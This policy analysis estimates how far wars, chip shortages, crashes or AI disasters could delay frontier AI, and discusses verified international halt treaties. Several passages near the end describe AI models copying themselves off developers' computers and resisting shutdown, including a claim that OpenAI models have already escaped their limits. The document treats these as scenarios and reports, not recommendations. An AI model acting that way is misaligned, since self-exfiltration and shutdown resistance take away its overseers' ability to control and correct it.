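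If a war stopped 90% of AI chip production and the rest continued at a constant rate, factories would add 0.16 units of compute a year instead of 1.6, where one unit is the world's total at the start. The total would reach 1.48 units after three years. Compute now grows that much in five months, so it would be about 31 months behind schedule. The frontier would be about 14 months behind if algorithms still improved threefold a year, and 31 months behind if they improved only in proportion to compute. Either delay would be longer than any the other shocks have caused so far, but training would not have to stop, because developers would still have their existing chips and could run each training job for longer.

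American developers would lose more than Chinese ones if Taiwan stopped supplying chips, because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, and Chinese companies increasingly rely on chips made at home. Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so three years without new supplies from Taiwan could erase the American lead. A war would also cause serious problems for China. Bloomberg Economics expected it to cut China's economic output by about 17% in the first year, compared with about 7% for the United States.

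### Earthquakes and the memory shortage

Natural disasters have interrupted chip production for days or months. In September 1999 an earthquake killed about 2,400 people in Taiwan and cut power to its chip factories, most of which recovered within a couple of weeks. After another strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. The longest interruption followed the Japanese earthquake of 2011. A factory belonging to Renesas, a maker of chips for cars, needed nearly three months to restart and about six to return its shipments to normal. Carmakers around the world had to cut production.

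Even a six-month recovery from an earthquake is much shorter than the three years it might take to replace Taiwan's chip industry, because earthquakes left the buildings, engineers and suppliers mostly in place. If all AI chip production stopped for two weeks, compute would fall two weeks behind schedule, and developers would probably not notice the delay among the usual late deliveries.

The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that if chip production fell, phone and computer makers would go short before AI developers did. AI data centres need large quantities of memory chips, and supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, published in December, gives IDC's forecast that shipments of phones and computers will each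 fall by about 14% this year. By contrast, Epoch AI found that the computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps to make them, doubled between the second and third quarters.

AI companies can outbid makers of cheap phones because a data centre earns far more from each memory chip, so a moderate loss of memory production would probably affect phone buyers first. But high demand from AI caused this shortage while factories were running normally. A war that closed factories would cut the total supply, and if nobody was making advanced chips, AI companies could not buy them at any price.

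### Whether war would speed up AI

A government at war might pay for AI that investors had stopped funding. The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. The US government's first grant for uranium research, in 1940, was $6,000. By the end of 1945 it had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which at its peak employed around 125,000 people and produced a working bomb about three years after the army took over. Fear of a German bomb started the project, but work continued after the Allies had good evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of that evidence.

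In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but it persuaded many Americans that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund science and language teaching, and the Pentagon had founded the research agency now called DARPA. NASA's annual spending rose from about $400 million in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966. Most of that increase followed President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send people to the Moon, made after the Soviet Union put the first man into space. A rival's success can therefore raise spending as much as an attack does, and a Chinese model overtaking the best American ones might have a similar effect.

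Government money would help AI less now than it helped the development of atomic bombs or rockets. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, according to a 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, about a sixth of what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026. After a war over Taiwan, the government would also be short of things it could not buy quickly, especially chip factories.

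Wars also take resources away from civilian technology. In 1942 American factories stopped making cars, radios and television sets for civilians, so television, which had only just gone on sale, did not spread until after the war. The US government can use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. In a major war it might take over chips to run existing models for the armed forces, which would leave fewer for training new ones. Investors might also demand higher interest or move their money somewhere safer. But AI is much more useful to the military than television was, so generals would probably want some of those chips used to keep training better models.

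The Iran war has so far been too small to slow American AI, and governments have reacted to the attacks on data centres mainly by looking for safer ways to build them. In November the US Army offered land at nine of its bases to commercial developers, who would also supply the electricity (Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026). A UN adviser quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) wanted Europe to slow down its "AI factories" instead, but it is hard to find a government that has done so because of the strikes.

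### Did bombing Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

One government might also attack another's AI projects to stop them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such sabotage should discourage great powers from racing to build superintelligence. This deterrent depends partly on whether sabotage would set a determined country back.

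On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the job much easier.

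The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputed this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack, only a loose interest in being able to build a bomb one day. International inspectors and French engineers would also have made it hard to divert plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. After the strike, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who later defected, said its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza was an unreliable witness on other matters, but inspectors discovered a very large programme after the 1991 war. By then Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

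Both sides may be partly right. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enriching uranium was a slower and more difficult route than plutonium. The strike may therefore have delayed any bomb made with the reactor while making Saddam much more determined to get a bomb. The delay in the formula may even have been negative, meaning that the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Nobody can settle the question, because it depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

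An attack on AI data centres would be less likely to create a programme from nothing, since the United States and China already have several huge ones. Neither could expand its AI workforce seventeenfold. But either might respond as Iraq did and continue the work in secret, moving it from companies that publish accounts and release products to hidden government projects. Foreign inspectors would find those projects much harder to count, so an attack meant to stop AI development could remove the conditions for an agreed halt.

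## How large the shock would have to be

In past disasters, the number of people killed had little relation to how long the technology was stopped. This grid sorts ten cases by how many people died and how long the affected activity stopped.

| Deaths | Less than a month | One month to a year | More than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's September pause | Waymo's freeway rides (first stop) | US funding for gain-of-function research |
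| 1 to 10 | Polio vaccinations after the Cutter accident | Uber's self-driving tests | Space Shuttle after *Challenger*, and again after *Columbia* |
| 11 to 1,000 | – | – | Boeing 737 MAX |
| More than 1,000 | US air travel after 11 September 2001 | Union Carbide's West Virginia plant after Bhopal | – |

Stops in the grid don't get longer as deaths rise. If they did, the cases would run from the top left to the bottom right. Ranking the cases by deaths and by length gives a correlation of −0.27, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly and −1 that they were opposite. Without the September 11 attacks, the correlation is −0.06, which is close to zero. Ten hand-picked cases can't establish much, and the stops differ in scope, since NASA grounded every shuttle while OpenAI paused only its own work. But if deaths were the main influence on length, even a rough list should show some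 sign of it.

COVID-19, the most extreme case, doesn't support the theory either. It caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that warns against waiting for a disaster. Governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even though stockpiling protective equipment and testing wastewater would help.

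Deaths matter because a company can't easily dismiss a crash that kills hundreds of people as a glitch. But deaths probably raise the chance of some response more than they affect how long it lasts.

### Why small shocks sometimes stop more

Officials who have the power to stop an activity may use it before anyone has died. The gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months because the government was funding the research. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes the episode as a "hazard" because nobody had yet been harmed.

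Having a remedy available makes a response to a shock more likely, but it can also shorten a halt. Airliners flew again two days after the September 11 attacks, partly because officials could search passengers more carefully. After an AI disaster, a developer with a new filter to offer would have a good argument for restarting. Advocates of a long halt need people to believe that no such remedy exists yet.

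How officials respond to a shock depends partly on whether they can identify its cause. After the second 737 MAX crash, they knew which aircraft to ground, but in an epidemic of unknown origin it would not be obvious what to stop.

The public reacts most strongly to the first disaster of its kind, but a regulator may be harsher after the second. California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars repeated a mistake it had promised to fix. A second, similar AI disaster a year after the first might therefore do more to change the law, even if it changed public opinion less.

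### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The public said 35%.

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. That implies a probability by 2031 of about 16% (0.62 × 0.25) for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions need not multiply exactly.

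Both groups also gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. They apparently think a restriction is about three times as likely as a deadly event over roughly the same period, so most of the restrictions they foresee would have to happen without such an event.

The US government may already have taken an action that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners, according to the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated. The institute had said it would check whether government action on GPT-5.6 met the definition.

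Neither the 62% nor the 50% is a forecast of a halt. An event could qualify with 50 deaths, about a seventh as many as in the two 737 MAX crashes. A restriction on releasing one model would leave its developer free to train the next. The forecasters most often expected the deadly event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. In both cases investigators could struggle to establish AI's role, and officials would have companies other than AI developers to regulate.

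Another survey seems much gloomier. In late 2025, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 kinds of AI risk. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they overlap heavily, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings. Losses from some risks, such as false information, can also build up without any single event. Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two surveys, which is a reason to distrust precise numbers from either.

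Forecasts of what governments would do after a disaster are scarce. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes one attempt, in which an average of five or six people answered each question. They gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly, so it did not have to kill anyone.

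The forecasters thus expected a disaster to triple the chance of limits, but still put that chance below 50%. They gave a 16% chance that a treaty would require the United States and China to be open with each other about large training runs by 2030, and a halt would take far more than openness.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated smaller steps. The same workshop gave a 15% chance that the government would require reports on large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023 without a disaster to prompt him, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Metaculus users, in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), gave a 2.5% chance that any of those companies would pause all training above some size for safety reasons before 2026. OpenAI did something very similar less than nine months after that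 deadline.

Broad new laws look less likely. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar from the think tank RAND, describes the chance of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years as low. That assessment doesn't assume a disaster, and one could change it.

### Six hypothetical shocks

Nobody can work out the effects of an AI disaster from past frequencies, because the worst kinds have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't even list all the events that need probabilities. They suggest having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

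The table applies the delay formula, D = T(1 − r) − c, to six hypothetical shocks. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The ranges for a crash and for a loss of chip production come from the earlier calculations about spending and compute, and the others are guesses informed by the precedents. The months regained, c, are zero for every shock except the attack, where they range from zero to three.

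| Shock | Need struck | Likely response | T (months) | r | Delay (months) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud at one leading developer | Money | Its funding disappears, and rivals take its customers and chips | 6–18 | 0.85–0.95 | 0 to 3 | Medium |
| Crash across the AI industry | Money | Spending falls to an earlier level and stays there | 12–36 | 0.35–0.75 | 3 to 23 | Medium |
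| Cyberattack with dozens of deaths and a disputed cause | Permission | New duties for hospitals and utilities, more AI for defence | 1–6 | 0.9–1 | 0 to 1 | Medium |
| AI agent that escapes control and causes about 100 deaths | Permission | US emergency order, then new safety rules | 2–12 | 0.4–0.8 | 0 to 7 | Low |
| Clearly attributed attack with thousands of deaths | Permission | Model withdrawn, training licensed, more AI for defence | 6–18 | 0.6–0.9 | −2 to 7 | Low |
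| War that stops most advanced chip production | Hardware | Rationing of chips, new factories elsewhere | 36 | 0.15–0.6 | 14 to 31 | Low |

Consider the attack with thousands of deaths. Suppose the government suspends frontier training for three months, during which developers keep up 30% of their normal progress by improving algorithms with the chips and models they have. Licensing then begins, and for nine months they progress at 80% of the normal rate. Over the whole year,

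r = (3 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.8) ÷ 12 = 0.675

If extra defence spending later lets them regain one month, the delay is

D = 12 × (1 − 0.675) − 1 = 2.9 months

At the favourable end for developers, the disruption lasts six months, progress continues at 90% of its normal rate and they regain three months. The delay, D, is then 6 × 0.1 − 3 = −2.4 months, which means the attack has sped AI up. At the other end, the disruption lasts 18 months, progress continues at 60% of its normal rate and developers regain nothing, so the delay is 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 months.

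After thousands of deaths, a president could order a suspension long enough to delay the frontier by more than three months, but the delay would not be much more than seven months if Chinese developers carried on at their usual pace. Loss of money or chips can cause longer delays because it can affect both countries at once. Even the war in the table would not halt development, though, since developers could keep training on their existing chips.

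### Why a halt needs more than one country

The longest delay a shock could cause depends on which developers keep working. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

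| Who stops | Who can continue | Longest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One American developer | Its American rivals | Under four months |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | Six or seven months |
| All American and Chinese developers | Companies elsewhere | Perhaps two years |
| Everyone, with inspections | Secret projects | As long as the agreement holds |

The two-year figure is very uncertain. The United States and China could lengthen it by denying chips to everyone else. Open-weight models could shorten it, because a company in a third country could start from a free model only months behind the frontier.

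Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore want an agreement that covers every country, starting with the United States and China. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Existing models would stay in use. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit, and training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 940 times the limit.

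Governments would enforce the limit by finding and watching the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each of those chips did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit (10²⁴ ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds). A secret project would have to run that long or use a much larger hidden cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find through its electricity use, its purchases or an informer.

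Inspections would be essential because governments cheat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Chips are easier to monitor than microbes because very few companies can make them, but inspectors would need to know whether a cluster was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

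The US and China have barely started on anything like this. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

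These agreements are more like the accident-reporting conventions that followed Chernobyl than a halt. But an incident channel could be very important in the first days after a shock, when each government would want to know whether the other had caused it.

China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They expect an AI catastrophe on the scale Chinese authorities have in mind to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, similar to California's legal definition. Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, but a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory can limit further development of a model that crosses one of its "red lines".

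### How long a halt could hold

A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they kept getting three times as efficient every year, a developer at the 10²⁴ limit could match today's GPT-6 Astra after t years, where 3ᵗ = 940:

t = ln 940 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.2 years

If algorithms improved sixfold each year, it would take 3.8 years. It should actually take longer, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, but an idea on a laptop is much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

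The treaty might not last that long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed a group of well-known arms and environmental treaties and found no clause stating when a treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Such treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

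The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. It is meant to give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. But a halt agreed in a panic could also legally end within four months of one government changing its mind. Finke assumes that members can't remotely disable each other's chips, in which case the main penalty for leaving would be a damaged reputation.

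Developers who expected the limits to expire on a fixed date would prepare by buying chips and planning large training runs. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year halt, they would return with nearly seven times as much and could quickly regain much of the lost time.

Public support would also be hard to maintain. In September, CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for using AI safely to either a ban or no regulation. A disaster could change those views for a while, but a ten-year halt would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

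A successful halt would also deprive its supporters of new evidence for keeping it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of speculative forecasts that reasonable people can reject. A disaster would give officials firmer evidence than a forecast. But after five years without another one, supporters would again have to rely on predictions, while companies could point to the benefits people had gone without.

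The pandemic treaty shows how quickly urgency can fade. Governments agreed to write it in December 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, and took more than three years to finish. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined.

### The case that a modest shock would be enough

AI has already been restricted without any deaths to prompt it, and few people would need to agree to a first halt. A handful of American companies do most of the leading work, their government has shown that it can act within days, and China's government has strong control over its own developers. Some companies might not resist, since Ortutay and Sanders report that some of their leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

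The most persuasive shock might have few victims. Suppose that, in the same month, an American model and a Chinese model each copied itself out of its developer's computers and resisted attempts to shut it down. At present, each government has reason to continue whatever the other does, because a lead is valuable and falling behind is dangerous. If both came to believe that nobody could control the next generation of models, neither would see any value in winning the race. Each would then prefer to stop as long as the other did, and their main problem would be verifying that the other had stopped.

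The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a precedent for a near miss that brought rivals together. It killed very few people, but it made nuclear war seem close. Within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. Each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the ban relied less on trust.

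A modest shock would also have more effect if it came at a bad time for investors. The Three Mile Island accident mostly hurt nuclear projects that were already in financial trouble. Similarly, if a model escaped during a market crash and frightened lenders, that could stop work that would have survived either the escape or the crash alone.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that fear would lead to a halt. After the missile crisis, both countries kept building nuclear weapons and testing them underground, so the treaty limited the arms race without ending it. OpenAI's models have already escaped their limits more than once, and President Trump responded by refusing to slow down. The two governments would need to conclude that the problem could not be fixed, and developers would have strong reasons to tell them otherwise.

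### The case that nothing short of a global disaster would be enough

Nuclear weapons also provide the best evidence on the other side. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. The cause was clear, and the weapon was new and terrifying. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it did not want to accept inspections while only the Americans had the bomb. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

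This case meets nearly every condition that a warning shot is supposed to need, but the demonstration made the weapon more desirable. An attack that revealed what a frontier model could do might have the same effect, because every government would see the danger of letting others have such a model and the advantage of owning a better one.

A larger disaster could also leave less attention for AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a severe pandemic might overwhelm governments while AI companies continued almost as before. *Will there be warning shots?* adds that the response to even an unambiguous warning could be minimal, unserious or badly counterproductive. On this view, none of the countries that were ahead would give up the race until people saw AI threatening everyone at once, including those countries' leaders.

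The history of the nuclear arms race would be a worse guide if an AI disaster began with a model disobeying its developer. Hiroshima gave no country a reason to fear that its own bombs would act on their own, because a government that owned a bomb could be fairly sure it wouldn't.

If only a global disaster could halt frontier AI development, a halt is unlikely soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period if AI progressed slowly, and a 5% chance if it progressed rapidly. Some respondents doubted that a disaster would reach that scale because they expected smaller ones to lead to protective rules first. A disaster that large might also leave no working government to enforce a halt.
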